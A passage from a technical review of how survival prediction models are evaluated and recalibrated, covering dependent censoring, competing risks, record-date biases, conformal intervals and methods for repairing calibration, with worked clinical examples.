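The method then adds an estimated probability of success for patients whose outcome is still unknown. For a fixed interval, the combined estimate is reliable in large samples if either the model of censoring or the model of these probabilities is correct. In simulations, using the partial histories gave narrower intervals with similar coverage. The researchers also applied the method to relapse-free time in a German breast cancer study, over a fixed horizon short enough for the available follow-up.

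A lower bound is easier to check than a two-sided interval. Testing the claim that a man will stay well for at least 5 months doesn't require following him beyond month 5. This may be why most earlier conformal work on censored data produced lower bounds and two-sided intervals came later. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) describes this history. Its method updates a patient's interval at a later decision time, using measurements taken since the start. On two public datasets, it shortened the median interval at year 5 by 9 to 60% compared with baseline methods, while coverage stayed close to the target. New information about patients can therefore make timing noticeably more predictable, and interval width is a good measure of the gain.

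*Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) compares conformal intervals with those read directly from the predicted curve, and reports coverage separately for each end. This matters because an interval may start too late for patients with early events even if its total coverage is right. In one simulated scenario, the direct intervals tended to cover too many events when censoring was medium or high. The conformal intervals generally came closer to the target coverage and were shorter on average.

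These guarantees weaken when a hospital's patients differ from those in the calibration group. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends an earlier method to this case and reports robust coverage in simulations with different amounts of censoring.

Intervals don't solve the problem of rare events. For the patient with a 2% risk in ten years, a correct 80% interval under a constant hazard runs from year 52 to year 1,140. Her doctor can more usefully tell her that she has a 98% chance of staying free of the disease for at least ten years. This is a lower bound on the event time, but it only restates her ten-year risk.

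## When lost follow-up, competing deaths and record dates distort the scores

Calibration checks, Brier scores and time errors depend on assumptions about patients whose outcomes are unknown. When those assumptions fail, the scores can make a model look better than it is. In a simulation by Lillelund and colleagues, a model's true integrated Brier score worsened nearly threefold while the usual estimate improved. Deaths from other causes and the dates in health records can mislead evaluators in a similar way, because the same error often affects both the model and the test.

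### Three assumptions about why patients leave

The simulation compares three kinds of censoring, where $E$ is the event time, $C$ the censoring time and $X$ the patient's recorded characteristics.

- *Random censoring* ($E \perp C$) means that leaving has nothing to do with the event. Patients leave because the study closes, or because they move house for reasons unrelated to their health.
- *Independent censoring* ($E \perp C \mid X$) means that leaving tells us nothing more about the event once we know the recorded characteristics. Patients with high-grade tumours may both relapse and drop out sooner, but within each grade those who leave have the same outlook as those who stay.
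- *Dependent censoring* means that the link remains even among patients with the same recorded characteristics. This happens in the same cancer study if nobody recorded the tumour grade.

Whether censoring is independent or dependent can therefore depend on what the hospital recorded. An evaluator can find evidence against random censoring by checking whether patients who leave differ from the others in age or tumour grade. But such comparisons cannot distinguish independent from dependent censoring, because nobody observes both the event time and the censoring time of the same patient.

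### A simulation with known event times

Lillelund and colleagues generated Weibull event and censoring times for 10,000 patients with ten characteristics each. They fitted a Cox model to the censored data and scored it on separate patients, once with the true event times and once with only the data a real evaluator would have. They did this in five censoring settings, with 100 random seeds.

Three of the settings had dependent censoring, with its strength set by Kendall's tau. With a tau of 0.5, the patient with the later event also has the later censoring time in 75% of pairs of patients with the same characteristics. With a tau of 0.75, this is true of 87.5% of pairs.

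The original paper shows the errors of the estimated scores only in a graph. Da Silva and Alvares (*The C-index illusion*, 2026) reran the simulation with the original code, matched the true scores to within 0.0005 and published the errors as numbers. The estimates in this table are the true scores plus those errors.

| Censoring | True C-index | Harrell's estimate | Uno's estimate | True integrated Brier score | Weighted estimate |
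|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Independent | 0.634 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Dependent, tau 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.648 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Dependent, tau 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.668 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 0.083 |
| Dependent, tau 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.245 | 0.058 |

In the first two settings, every estimate is within 0.008 of the truth. With the strongest dependence, the model's probabilities are about as useful as giving every patient a 50% chance at every horizon, which scores 0.25, but an evaluator would see 0.058, the best result in the column. The true C-index falls by only 0.025 over the same range, so the model still ranks patients nearly as well as before.

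Despite its censoring weights, Uno's version of the C-index is further from the true value than Harrell's in all three settings with dependent censoring. Dropping the censored patients is even worse, making the integrated Brier score look better than it is by 0.055 under random censoring and by 0.220 at a tau of 0.75.

Patients who leave early are also the ones who would have had the event early. The Cox model is fitted mostly to the healthier patients who remain, so it predicts events too late. The test data are missing the same kind of patient, and the weights count healthier patients in their place, which makes the late predictions look correct.

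Poor training explains only part of the distortion. *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the scored model was the one that generated the data. That model's concordance and Brier score on censored data still moved away from their values on uncensored data as the dependence between event and censoring times grew.

The choice of software can add to the error. At a tau of 0.5, da Silva and Alvares found that one package overestimated Uno's C by 0.135 and another by 0.066 on the same predictions and data. They attribute the discrepancy to how the packages handle ties and extreme weights, which hardly matters under independent censoring.

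### Matching the metric to the model

To avoid such errors, Lillelund and colleagues propose that a metric's assumptions about censoring should be no stronger than the model's. They criticise HACSurv, a model designed for dependent censoring, because its developers claimed state-of-the-art results on real data using Antolini's C-index and a Brier score with Kaplan-Meier weights. Neither measure is valid if censoring is dependent.

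Their own simulation allows a test of the rule. A Cox model needs only independent censoring, whereas Kaplan-Meier weights assume random censoring, so the weighted Brier score breaks the rule in all five settings. It is nonetheless accurate in two of them, including the one with independent censoring. The error becomes large only when the data themselves violate the metric's assumption by a wide margin. (Censoring that depends more strongly on patients' characteristics could do more harm.)

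Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee a fair score either. If tumour grade affects both dropout and survival but nobody recorded it, a Cox model and a metric that both assume independent censoring satisfy the rule and are both wrong. The right metric depends on why patients left. The rule is more useful as a check on consistency. Developers who build a model for dependent censoring expect it in their data, so they can't then rely on a score that assumes censoring is independent.

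### Weights based on patients' characteristics

If censoring is independent but not random, the usual remedy is to replace the single probability of remaining under observation, $\hat G(t)$, with one that depends on each patient's characteristics, $\hat G(t \mid x)$. A patient from a group that tends to leave early then gets a larger weight. In the earlier example, a forecast of 33% scored best although the true probability was 50%. With correct patient-specific weights, 50% would score best.

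Hospitals give priority for liver transplants to patients with a high MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease, so the patients most at risk of dying on the waiting list are often the first to leave it. *Concordance Indices for Risk Scores With Policy Evaluations* examined registrations from 2002 to 2022. The MELD score had a concordance of 0.864 with weights designed for this situation, 0.854 on Harrell's version and 0.832 on Uno's. These differences are small, but researchers revising the formula may be looking for an equally small gain.

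The weights are only as accurate as the model used to estimate them. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, tested the weights on 12 datasets, most of them medical. They fitted Cox models to the real event and censoring times and drew new times from those models, so they knew every event time. They then hid some of the patients' characteristics, which turns independent censoring into dependent censoring.

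Weights from a Cox model reduced the average error in the integrated Brier score by up to 8% compared with Kaplan-Meier weights when the researchers kept all the characteristics or the most predictive ones. The error rose by 2% when they kept a random quarter of the characteristics. Results on individual datasets varied far more. When the researchers kept all the characteristics, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.055 on brain cancer records but rose from 0.092 to 0.148 on another set of cancer records.

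### Copulas and a number the data cannot supply

For dependent censoring, the same researchers propose a Brier score based on a copula, a formula that joins two distributions and fixes how closely they move together. Here it joins the event times and the censoring times. The copula-graphic estimator then takes the place of the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

$$\hat S(t) = \varphi^{-1}\left(\sum_{t_j \le t}\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{n_j-d_j}{N}\right) - \varphi\!\left(\frac{n_j}{N}\right)\right]\right),$$

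where $N$ is the number of patients at the start, $n_j$ the number under observation just before time $t_j$, and $d_j$ the number of events at that time. The function $\varphi$ depends on the copula. With $\varphi(u) = -\ln u$ the result is the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate. The Clayton copula, which the simulation used, has $\varphi(u) = u^{-\theta}-1$, and $\theta$ equals twice Kendall's tau divided by one minus tau.

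Suppose 100 women finish treatment for breast cancer. Fifty leave the study at month 6, before anyone has relapsed, and 10 of the other 50 relapse at month 12. A model had given every woman a 20% risk of relapse by month 12.

| Assumed tau | Estimated risk by month 12 | Implied relapses among the 50 who left | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 19 | 1.4 |
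| 0.5 | 45% | 35 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 58% | 48 | 2.9 |

All four rows fit the data equally well. The model could be perfectly calibrated or could predict about a third of the relapses, depending on a number that we can't estimate from these records. Without assuming a copula, we know only that the true risk lies between 10% (if none of the women who left had relapsed) and 60% (if all of them had).

The proposed score uses this estimator to fill in event times and set weights for censored patients, as the margin method does for time error. On the 12 datasets, its average error was 12 to 16% smaller than with Kaplan-Meier weights. The gain was modest, with the error falling from 0.101 to 0.089 when all characteristics were available. The copula alone reduced the error by 4 to 8%, and the rest of the reduction came from giving less weight to patients who left early. Nearly half of the largest average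 gain came from a single dataset.

The copula score was also worse for picking good models. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner compared five models on each dataset and counted how often at least two of the true top three were in the top three by each score. This happened in 448 of 480 trials (93%) with Kaplan-Meier weights and in 382 (80%) with the copula score. Choosing three of the five models at random would succeed 70% of the time. On intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, the copula score succeeded in only 13 of 40 trials, well below chance. So the usual weights remain a reasonable way to choose between models on one dataset, even when the score itself is wrong.

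One objection to all such corrections is that they replace one assumption nobody can check with another. Lillelund and colleagues reply that ignoring dependent censoring may be worse than correcting for some of it. Based on the table of relapses, one middle course is to treat tau as unknown and report how the result changes with it. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis across plausible copulas and strengths of dependence.

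Da Silva and Alvares tested a published model of hard-drive failure under different assumed levels of dependence between censoring and failure, measured by tau. As tau rose from 0 to 0.75, Uno's C fell from 0.868 to about 0.80 and the integrated Brier score worsened from 0.044 to 0.053. The conclusion that the model ranks drives well therefore doesn't depend on assuming random censoring, although the exact score does.

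### Deaths from other causes

When a patient dies before developing a disease, the death is a competing event, meaning one that makes the event of interest impossible. Treating the death as censoring overstates the risk of the disease, because it assumes the patient could still develop it, like someone who had moved to another city.

Take patients with a constant hazard of 0.02 per year for a disease and 0.05 per year for death without it. To develop the disease at time $t$, a patient must first have escaped both, so the ten-year risk is

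$$\int_0^{10} 0.02\,e^{-(0.02+0.05)t}\,dt = \frac{0.02}{0.07}\left(1-e^{-0.7}\right) = 0.144.$$

If the analyst censors the deaths, the second hazard disappears from the formula and the result is $1-e^{-0.2}$, or 0.181.

| Outcome after ten years | Counting both events | Censoring the other event |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Death without the disease | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| Neither | 49.7% | 49.7% |
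| **Total** | **100%** | **107.1%** |

The 18.1% is the risk in a hypothetical population where nobody dies before the event could occur. It can interest researchers studying causes, but it is rarely what a patient wants to know.

Censoring deaths distorts the timing even more. Only 29% of these patients will ever develop the disease, so the group as a whole has no median time to disease. Half of those who do develop it will do so within 9.9 years. With deaths censored, the median for the group appears to be 35 years.

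The Aalen-Johansen estimator handles this correctly. At each event time it multiplies the share of patients still alive and free of the disease by the fraction of them who develop it, then adds up the results:

$$\hat F_1(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_j^-)\,\frac{d_{1j}}{n_j}.$$

Here $d_{1j}$ counts only cases of the disease, and $\hat S(t_j^-)$ is the estimated probability of having had neither event before $t_j$. If 20 of 100 patients die in the first year and 8 of the remaining 80 develop the disease in the second, the estimate is $0.8 \times 8/80$, or 8%, which matches the 8 patients out of 100 who developed it. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives 10%.

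Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, measured how competing deaths affect the validation of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which is used in many referral decisions. They applied it to 13,489 patients with advanced kidney disease in a Swedish registry. Within five years, 20% had kidney failure and 25% died without it. The formula's five-year calibration looked excellent against Kaplan-Meier estimates, but the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.76 against estimates that accounted for competing deaths. In the tenth of patients at highest predicted risk, the formula predicted kidney failure for 81%, and 58% had it.

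The developers had fitted the formula with Cox regression, which censored the deaths, so a test that also censored them could not reveal the problem. Over two years the ratio was much better, at 0.94, because fewer patients had time to die. This is reassuring because KDIGO suggests preparing for dialysis at a two-year risk of 40%.

Ranking measures also need to be adjusted for competing deaths. Harrell's C treats a patient who died in year 3 without kidney failure as someone who might still develop it, so it can't compare her with a patient who developed it in year 5. Ramspek and colleagues describe a simple correction by Wolbers for data with little or no loss to follow-up. It sets the dead patient's event time to infinity, so the patient who developed kidney failure should have the higher predicted risk.

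These errors can change how many people doctors treat. In *The relevance of competing risk adjustment in cardiovascular risk prediction models*, Hageman, Dorresteijn and colleagues (2023) compared a Cox model with a Fine and Gray model, a regression that allows for competing events. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 44% of the population using the Cox model and 34% using the Fine and Gray model.

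Evaluators can use published methods for handling competing risks. *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks* (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) gives guidance on calibration, discrimination, prediction error and clinical usefulness, with breast cancer data and code. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* (Austin, Putter and colleagues, 2022) covers calibration curves for models with competing risks.

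### What a date in a health record means

The event times themselves can also be wrong. In health records, a diagnosis code gives the date when someone recorded a disease, which may be long after it began. MOTOR predicts these recorded dates. Even an event with a clear date may depend on a clinical decision. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation defines kidney failure as the start of dialysis or a transplant, so a clinic that starts dialysis earlier has earlier events among equally ill patients.

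The delay between the onset of a disease and its diagnosis can last years. Harris, Klein and colleagues (1992) estimated it for type 2 diabetes, then called NIDDM, in *Onset of NIDDM Occurs at Least 4–7 yr Before Clinical Diagnosis*. They measured how common diabetic eye damage was in American and Australian patients at different times since diagnosis, then extended the trend back in a straight line to the point where nobody would have any, about four to seven years before diagnosis. This method is rough, and wider screening may have shortened the delay since then. But a model that predicts new diabetes codes over the next five years is probably finding many people who already have the disease.

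None of the measures in an ordinary evaluation would reveal a delay in recording. If doctors recorded every case exactly four years late, a model could predict the recorded dates with ideal calibration and no time error, but its predictions would still be four years late for the disease itself.

Differences in how long patients wait for a diagnosis also affect ranking. Suppose two men develop the same disease in month 10. One sees his doctor every 3 months and is diagnosed in month 12, while the other goes every two years and is diagnosed in month 24. A model that has learned to recognise frequent visitors will give the first man a higher risk score, and the C-index will count the pair as correct.

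Visits also limit how precisely anyone can test a prediction of onset. If patients have a reliable test once a year, the recorded date is on average six months after the disease began. A model that predicted every onset exactly would therefore have a mean absolute error of six months against the record. Adding six months to each prediction would cut the error to three months. A model could remove the rest only by predicting when patients' appointments fall.

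The end of follow-up is equally uncertain, because patients seldom tell the hospital that they are leaving. MOTOR and ORA treat a code as censored if it hasn't appeared when the record ends, but this rule doesn't account for why the record ended. Suppose 100 patients finish treatment, 10 of them relapse in month 12 and come to the hospital, and 90 stay well. Of those 90, 45 have a routine visit after month 12, and 45 made their last visit in month 6. If the analyst ends follow-up at the last visit, only 55 patients remain under observation in month 12, and the estimated risk is 10/55, or 18%, instead of 10%. This censoring is dependent, because patients who relapse are more likely to return than patients who stay well.

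Ending everyone's follow-up when the database closes would give the right answer here, but it would underestimate the risk if some of the 45 had moved away and relapsed elsewhere. The best solution is an end date unrelated to the patient's health, such as the end of insurance cover or the closing date of a national registry. A single hospital can rarely follow patients as completely as a national registry can. The Swedish kidney registry covers 98% of the country's kidney clinics, and Ramspek and colleagues lost no patients from it before their closing date.

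### Checks to run and report

1. Count the patients who had the event, had a competing event, left early or reached the end of the study, separately for each horizon.
2. Compare the patients who left early with those who stayed. If they differ, calculate the scores with both ordinary and characteristic-based censoring weights, and report both results.
3. Recalculate the main result for several assumed strengths of dependent censoring, and state how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.
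4. Use the Aalen-Johansen estimator for observed risks whenever a competing event is possible. If the separate risks and the chance of having no event add up to more than 100%, something is wrong.
5. State what each date records and how the analysis decides that follow-up has ended. Repeat the analysis with another reasonable end date, and again without events recorded in the first few months, which may have begun before the prediction.
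6. Name the software and its version, with the settings for ties, weights and time limits.

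## Re-scoring and repairing models that rank well

When researchers score a model that ranks patients well on other measures, they often find errors in its probabilities. These errors range from one or two percentage points to more than 25, and only sometimes change which model looks best. A hospital can correct many of them without changing how the model ranks patients, but it needs outcomes from its own patients to do so. The correction improves predicted times much less than it improves probabilities.

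### Three published models outside medicine

In July 2026, da Silva and Alvares re-scored models from three published studies that had reported a C-index but no calibration measure or Brier score. The models predict when hard drives fail, when borrowers default on peer-to-peer loans, and when members of question-and-answer websites stop taking part. The researchers rebuilt the models from public data and preregistered five hypotheses. The p-values below are corrected for testing all five.

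| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Adjusted p-value | Null rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The C-index and integrated Brier score order the models differently | All three | Opposite order for the two loan models, same order elsewhere | 0.16 | No |
| A model with a C-index of at least 0.90 fails D-calibration | Hard drives | C-index 0.9595, fails | 10⁻¹³⁵ | Yes |
| Treating early repayment as censoring overstates defaults | Loans | 22.2% instead of 20.0% at 12 months | 0.045 | Yes, narrowly |
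| The C-index depends heavily on a few predictors | Hard drives | Removing any one lowers it by less than 0.03 | 1.00 | No |
| The Brier score gets worse at later horizons | Websites | 0.163 at 12 months, 0.194 at 36 | 0.004 | Yes |

D-calibration tests whether events fall evenly across the predicted survival curves. The hard-drive model's unadjusted p-value on this test was 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶. Lillelund and colleagues note that a p-value is harder to interpret than an error in probability or time. The hard-drive model's p-value corresponds to a chi-square statistic of about 660 for 17,826 drives, but the shares in the ten bins were off by only 1.8 percentage points on average. With the same shares but 400 drives, the statistic would be about 15 and the model would pass.

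The errors at fixed horizons are easier to judge:

| Horizon | Predicted risk | Observed risk | Difference | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.13% | 4.30% | 1.17 points | 1.37 |
| 24 months | 8.29% | 9.63% | 1.34 points | 1.16 |
| 36 months | 12.41% | 14.55% | 2.14 points | 1.17 |

With a gap of 1.17 points, the model predicted about 558 drive failures in the first year, but 766 drives failed. Anyone who had ordered spares from that prediction would have been about 200 short.

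Da Silva and Alvares scored this model on the same drives they had used to fit it. They planned to test it on separate drives, but the model did not converge when they fitted it to the training drives alone. The result therefore shows that the model fits its own data imperfectly, but its error on new drives is unknown.

The C-index of 0.96 is also poor evidence that the model could warn of failures in advance, because it is based on readings from each drive's last day. The original paper doesn't specify which day's sensor readings it used, so the researchers chose the last. One reading is the hours of use, which on that day is a close proxy for the drive's lifetime. Following the original study, the researchers also included healthy drives only if they were more than seven years old, but included failed drives of any age. Removing three readings related to age and use lowered the C-index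 to 0.87, although removing any one of them alone made little difference.

### The loan and website results

Of the two loan models, the ordinary Cox model had the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650), but the boosted version, which combines many small decision trees, had the better integrated Brier score (0.481 against 0.547). The test for a reversal was not statistically significant, but with only two models it had almost no power to detect one.

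The reversal may not be real, because the boosted model had the higher C-index in the original study, 0.674 against 0.659, and would have come first on both measures with that score. The rebuilt version fell short of its published score, probably because the original paper doesn't give all the model's settings. Both Brier scores are also strangely high, since predicting 50% for every loan at every horizon should score about 0.25. Either the probabilities are very poor or the censoring weights are distorting the scores.

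For loans, early repayment is a competing event because a borrower who has repaid can no longer default. Treating it as censoring always raises the estimated default rate. The increase was 2.2 percentage points overall, and ranged from 0.2 points for the safest credit rating to 3.9 for the riskiest. This is an error in estimating default rates from the data, and doesn't show that the Cox models' predictions are wrong.

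The preregistered rule required an overall difference above 2 points and support from three of five credit ratings, but the data had seven. Da Silva and Alvares count only the three ratings with differences above 2 points as support, and accept that a proportional rule requiring five of seven would not have led to a rejection. They may be too strict, because the protocol in their appendix requires only a positive difference within each rating, and all seven had one.

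The website result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The model's Brier score worsened at later horizons, but so did the score of a Kaplan-Meier curve that gives everyone the same prediction. The model's score was better than the curve's by 13.5% at 12 months, 13.2% at 24 and 14.5% at 36, so there is no evidence that the model deteriorated relative to the curve.

All seven rebuilt models failed D-calibration, although the researchers had preregistered only one of those tests. The models' average bin errors ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 points. The paper's title, *The C-index illusion*, overstates its evidence. The results show that a C-index misses errors that can matter, but they give little reason to think that choosing a model by its C-index usually leads to the wrong choice.

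### Larger errors in clinical models

Some clinical models have much larger errors. Boulitsakis Logothetis, Wood and Liò (2026), in *KAPLAN*, compared a new neural network with nine other methods on six clinical datasets, dividing each into training and test patients in ten different ways. On SUPPORT, a set of records from seriously ill hospital patients, each of four measures put a different method first:

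| Method | Antolini's C | Integrated Brier score | Average calibration gap (ICI) | D-calibration passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHit | **0.673** | 0.259 | 26.2 points | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSurv | 0.666 | **0.183** | 3.8 points | 3 of 10 |
| Cox regression | 0.661 | 0.184 | **2.9 points** | 5 of 10 |
| HARE, a flexible hazard regression | 0.664 | 0.186 | 3.1 points | **9 of 10** |
| SuMo-Net | 0.642 | 0.199 | 7.8 points | 0 of 10 |

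DeepHit's C-index was 0.012 higher than Cox regression's, but its predicted risks at the median event time were off by 26 points on average. Its integrated Brier score was also worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. The other differences in Brier score are too small to matter much.

DeepHit's training rewards correct ordering, which may explain its poor probabilities. The researchers also chose every method's settings, including the weight DeepHit gives to ranking, to maximise the C-index, so these figures don't show how well calibrated DeepHit could be. Kantidakis and colleagues tuned their neural networks with the C-index and, separately, with the integrated Brier score, and got slightly better performance with the Brier score.

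A model trained with a ranking reward can still give well-calibrated probabilities. On the intensive care records in MIMIC-III, DeepHit had a C-index of 0.810 and an average calibration gap below one point, and it passed all ten tests. Training with a proper score doesn't guarantee good calibration either. SuMo-Net, which Rindt and colleagues train on the likelihood, passed only 20 of 60 tests across the six datasets, compared with 34 for DeepHit and 52 for Cox regression.

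Graf and colleagues' comparison of Cox models with random survival forests also shows why one measure is not enough. They based their simulations on two trials, one with 312 liver patients and one with 474 prostate cancer patients. When hazards were not proportional, which violates the Cox model's main assumption, the Cox model often had better overall performance than the forests despite its usually lower C-index. They cite a dozen earlier comparisons on clinical data, only one of which examined ranking, calibration and overall performance together.

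### Refitting the baseline hazard

The simplest repair applies to Cox models, including neural versions such as DeepSurv. These models multiply a baseline hazard, shared by all patients, by $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the patient's risk score. A hospital can keep the scores and re-estimate the cumulative baseline hazard from its own patients with Breslow's formula:

$$\hat H_0(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \frac{d_j}{\sum_{i:\,t_i \ge t_j} e^{r_i}}, \qquad \hat S(t \mid x) = \exp\!\big(-\hat H_0(t)\,e^{r(x)}\big).$$

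Here $d_j$ is the number of events at time $t_j$, and the sum in the denominator covers everyone still under observation then. If we add up $\hat H_0(t_i)\,e^{r_i}$ over all patients, each event time contributes $d_j$, so the total predicted by the refitted model equals the number of observed events. The risk scores don't change, so the C-index stays the same.

Refitting corrects the overall level of risk but not its spread. The hospital whose model predicted half the true one-year risk illustrates the difference. Multiplying every patient's hazard by 2.48 gives the correct total of 308 relapses, but the predictions are still too high for four groups and too low for the fifth. A second correction also adjusts the spread, using the calibration line fitted earlier:

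$$\ln(-\ln \hat S_{\text{new}}) = 1.11 + 1.13\,\ln(-\ln \hat S_{\text{old}}).$$

| Original prediction | Observed risk | After one multiplier | After intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| 40% | 80% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| **Average gap: 15.4 points** | | **3.3 points** | **1.8 points** |

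Both corrections keep the groups in the same order, so ranking measures stay the same. The remaining gaps would probably be larger in new patients, because the corrections were fitted and tested on the same patients. A fair evaluation needs patients whose data were not used for training or recalibration.

### Recalibrating without assuming a shape

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the best-fitting curve that never reverses the order of the predictions. When a group with higher predicted risk has a lower observed risk than the group below it, isotonic regression merges the two and gives both their average observed risk. In the hospital example, observed risk rises from each group to the next, so it would replace the predictions with the observed risks. With few patients, the curve follows random variation too closely. Merging also creates ties, which can change the C-index slightly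 even though no pair is reversed.

To extend this to whole survival curves with censored patients, Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Isotonic Survival Regression*, proceed as follows.

1. Fit a Cox or neural Cox model, and a model of censoring, to the training patients.
2. For each patient in a separate calibration group, correct the predicted survival probability at each time using what happened to that patient.
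3. Fit a surface to these corrected values that never rises with time or with the risk score.
4. Read new patients' survival curves off that surface.

The correction in the second step is

$$\tilde S(t \mid x) = \hat S(t \mid x) - \int_0^t \frac{\hat S(t \mid x)}{\hat S(u \mid x)\,\hat G(u \mid x)}\,d\hat M(u \mid x),$$

where $\hat G$ is the estimated probability of still being under observation and $d\hat M$ is the observed event count minus the predicted hazard at each moment. If nobody is censored, the formula gives 1 for a patient who is event-free at time $t$ and 0 for anyone else, however poor the original model was. With censoring, it is correct on average if either the survival model or the censoring model is correct, provided that censoring is independent given patients' characteristics.

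Jain and colleagues report better calibration on synthetic and clinical data. Their main theoretical guarantee for individual survival curves assumes that a patient with a higher risk score has a lower chance of survival at every time, so survival curves cannot cross. They also prove that the results remain calibrated on average without this assumption.

### Shifting the predicted times

*Conformalized Survival Distributions* changes predicted times instead of probabilities, and works with any model that produces survival curves.

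1. Fit the model, then choose a set of patients for calibration.
2. For each of these patients, find the times at which the predicted curve falls to chosen levels, such as 90%, 80% and so on.
3. At each level $\rho$, subtract the actual event time from the predicted time, and sort these differences across patients.
4. Take the difference in position $\rho(n+1)$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients. Subtract it from every patient's predicted time at that level.

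For censored patients, the method draws 1,000 possible event times from the part of the Kaplan-Meier curve after they left, and gives each observed event the same total weight.

At the 50% level, every patient's median moves by the same number of months, so the order of the medians and Harrell's C stay the same. Antolini's version of C may change if the curves cross, because different levels can move by different amounts.

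Shifting every median by the same amount can't fully correct errors that grow with the predicted time. Model A predicted twice the actual time for each of the four observed relapses, so its medians were 4, 8, 12 and 20 months too late. The method uses only those four women, takes the third-smallest difference, and moves every median 12 months earlier. The new medians are 0 (after raising a negative time to zero), 4, 12 and 28 months. The average error falls from 11 months to 4, and the C-index is still 1.00. Halving the predictions would have reduced the average error to zero.

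The researchers tested seven models on 11 datasets, which gave 76 comparisons because one model failed on one dataset:

| Measure | Better after the correction | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 13 (0 significant) | 3 (0) | 60 |
| D-calibration error | 68 (35) | 8 (1) | 0 |
| Average curve against Kaplan-Meier | 56 (30) | 20 (7) | 0 |
| Integrated Brier score | 61 (14) | 12 (0) | 3 |
| Mean absolute error in time | 45 (4) | 30 (0) | 1 |

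The last row matters most for claims about timing. Calibration improved in most comparisons, but time error improved significantly in only 4 of 76 and got worse in 30. Correcting the average position of the curves adds no information about which patient will relapse in month 8 and which in month 20.

Repairing a model after training still looks better than adding a calibration penalty during training. When the researchers increased the weight of one such penalty, X-cal, calibration improved, but the C-index fell to about 0.5 on two datasets, meaning the model ranked patients about as well as chance.

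### Repair without bins

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KSP*, adjust a finished model to reduce its largest calibration gap, which they define as

$$\text{KS-cal} = \sup_{x \in [0,1]} \big|\tilde F(x) - x\big|.$$

Here $\tilde F(x)$ is the share of patients who had the event by the time their predicted risk reached $x$. Censored patients are spread over the higher values, as in D-calibration. In the earlier example with doubled times, the gap is largest at the predicted median, and KS-cal is 0.25.

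This measure needs neither bins nor a separate Kaplan-Meier estimate. Park and colleagues report consistently better calibration than existing methods on a range of real datasets, while predictive accuracy stays high. In their presentation of the work, they add that the method preserves the time-dependent C-index. They also say it is less robust to tied event times and sensitive to models that divide time into intervals. Tied event times and such models are both common with health records.

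They also present a theorem that KS-cal approaches zero only if the predicted distribution is the true one. This can't hold for survival models in general, because giving everyone the population's Kaplan-Meier curve also brings KS-cal to zero, so the result must depend heavily on the theorem's conditions. Like D-calibration, KS-cal can also look reassuring for rare events. It is only 0.01 in the earlier example, where the predicted risk is 1% and the true risk is 2%.

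### How far good ranking makes up for poor calibration

Like the halving of Model A's predictions, these methods support the view that good ranking is harder to obtain than good calibration. The SUPPORT results also support it. Across the ten methods, the C-index varied only from 0.642 to 0.673, while the average calibration gap varied from 3 to 26 points. Better ranking seems hard to extract from those records, but an ordinary Cox model was well calibrated. DeepHit's small gain in ranking also weakens the case for choosing it and repairing it.

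Repairing a model also requires observed outcomes, often many of them. If a hospital estimates its observed-to-expected ratio from 100 events, the margin of error is about 20% in either direction. With 10 events, the true ratio could be nearly twice the estimate or only about half of it. For a disease with a one-year risk of 1%, collecting 100 events means following 10,000 patients for a year. A new clinic may therefore be unable to correct a model's probabilities, even if the model's published C-index is excellent.

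The error may also differ between patients with the same score. Suppose a model gives 200 women a 20% risk, but the true risk is 10% for half of them and 30% for the others. The group as a whole is calibrated, so any correction based only on the score must leave all the women at 20%. Separating the two halves requires information that the score doesn't contain, such as tumour type, and would also improve the ranking. A model that ranks well can therefore be repaired only to the extent that its score already captures the differences in risk between patients. Park and colleagues leave calibration for particular kinds of patient to future work.

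The same problem affects the timing of predicted deaths even when one-year risks are right. In the invented illness where surgery patients die in the first month and drug patients in the last, a Cox model with a refitted baseline could predict the right number of deaths in each group by the end of the year, but it would predict deaths in both months for both groups.

Finally, a repaired model can become inaccurate again. The guarantee behind conformalized survival distributions requires future patients to resemble the calibration patients. If a new treatment lowered every patient's hazard by 30%, a corrected risk of 20% would be too high, because the true risk would be 14.5%. The order of patients' risks would stay the same, so a hospital monitoring only the C-index could easily miss the change. Refitting the baseline to the latest two years of follow-up would help, but it would leave fewer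 events to fit. A ten-year prediction would also need data on later years, which patients who started the new treatment two years ago cannot yet provide.
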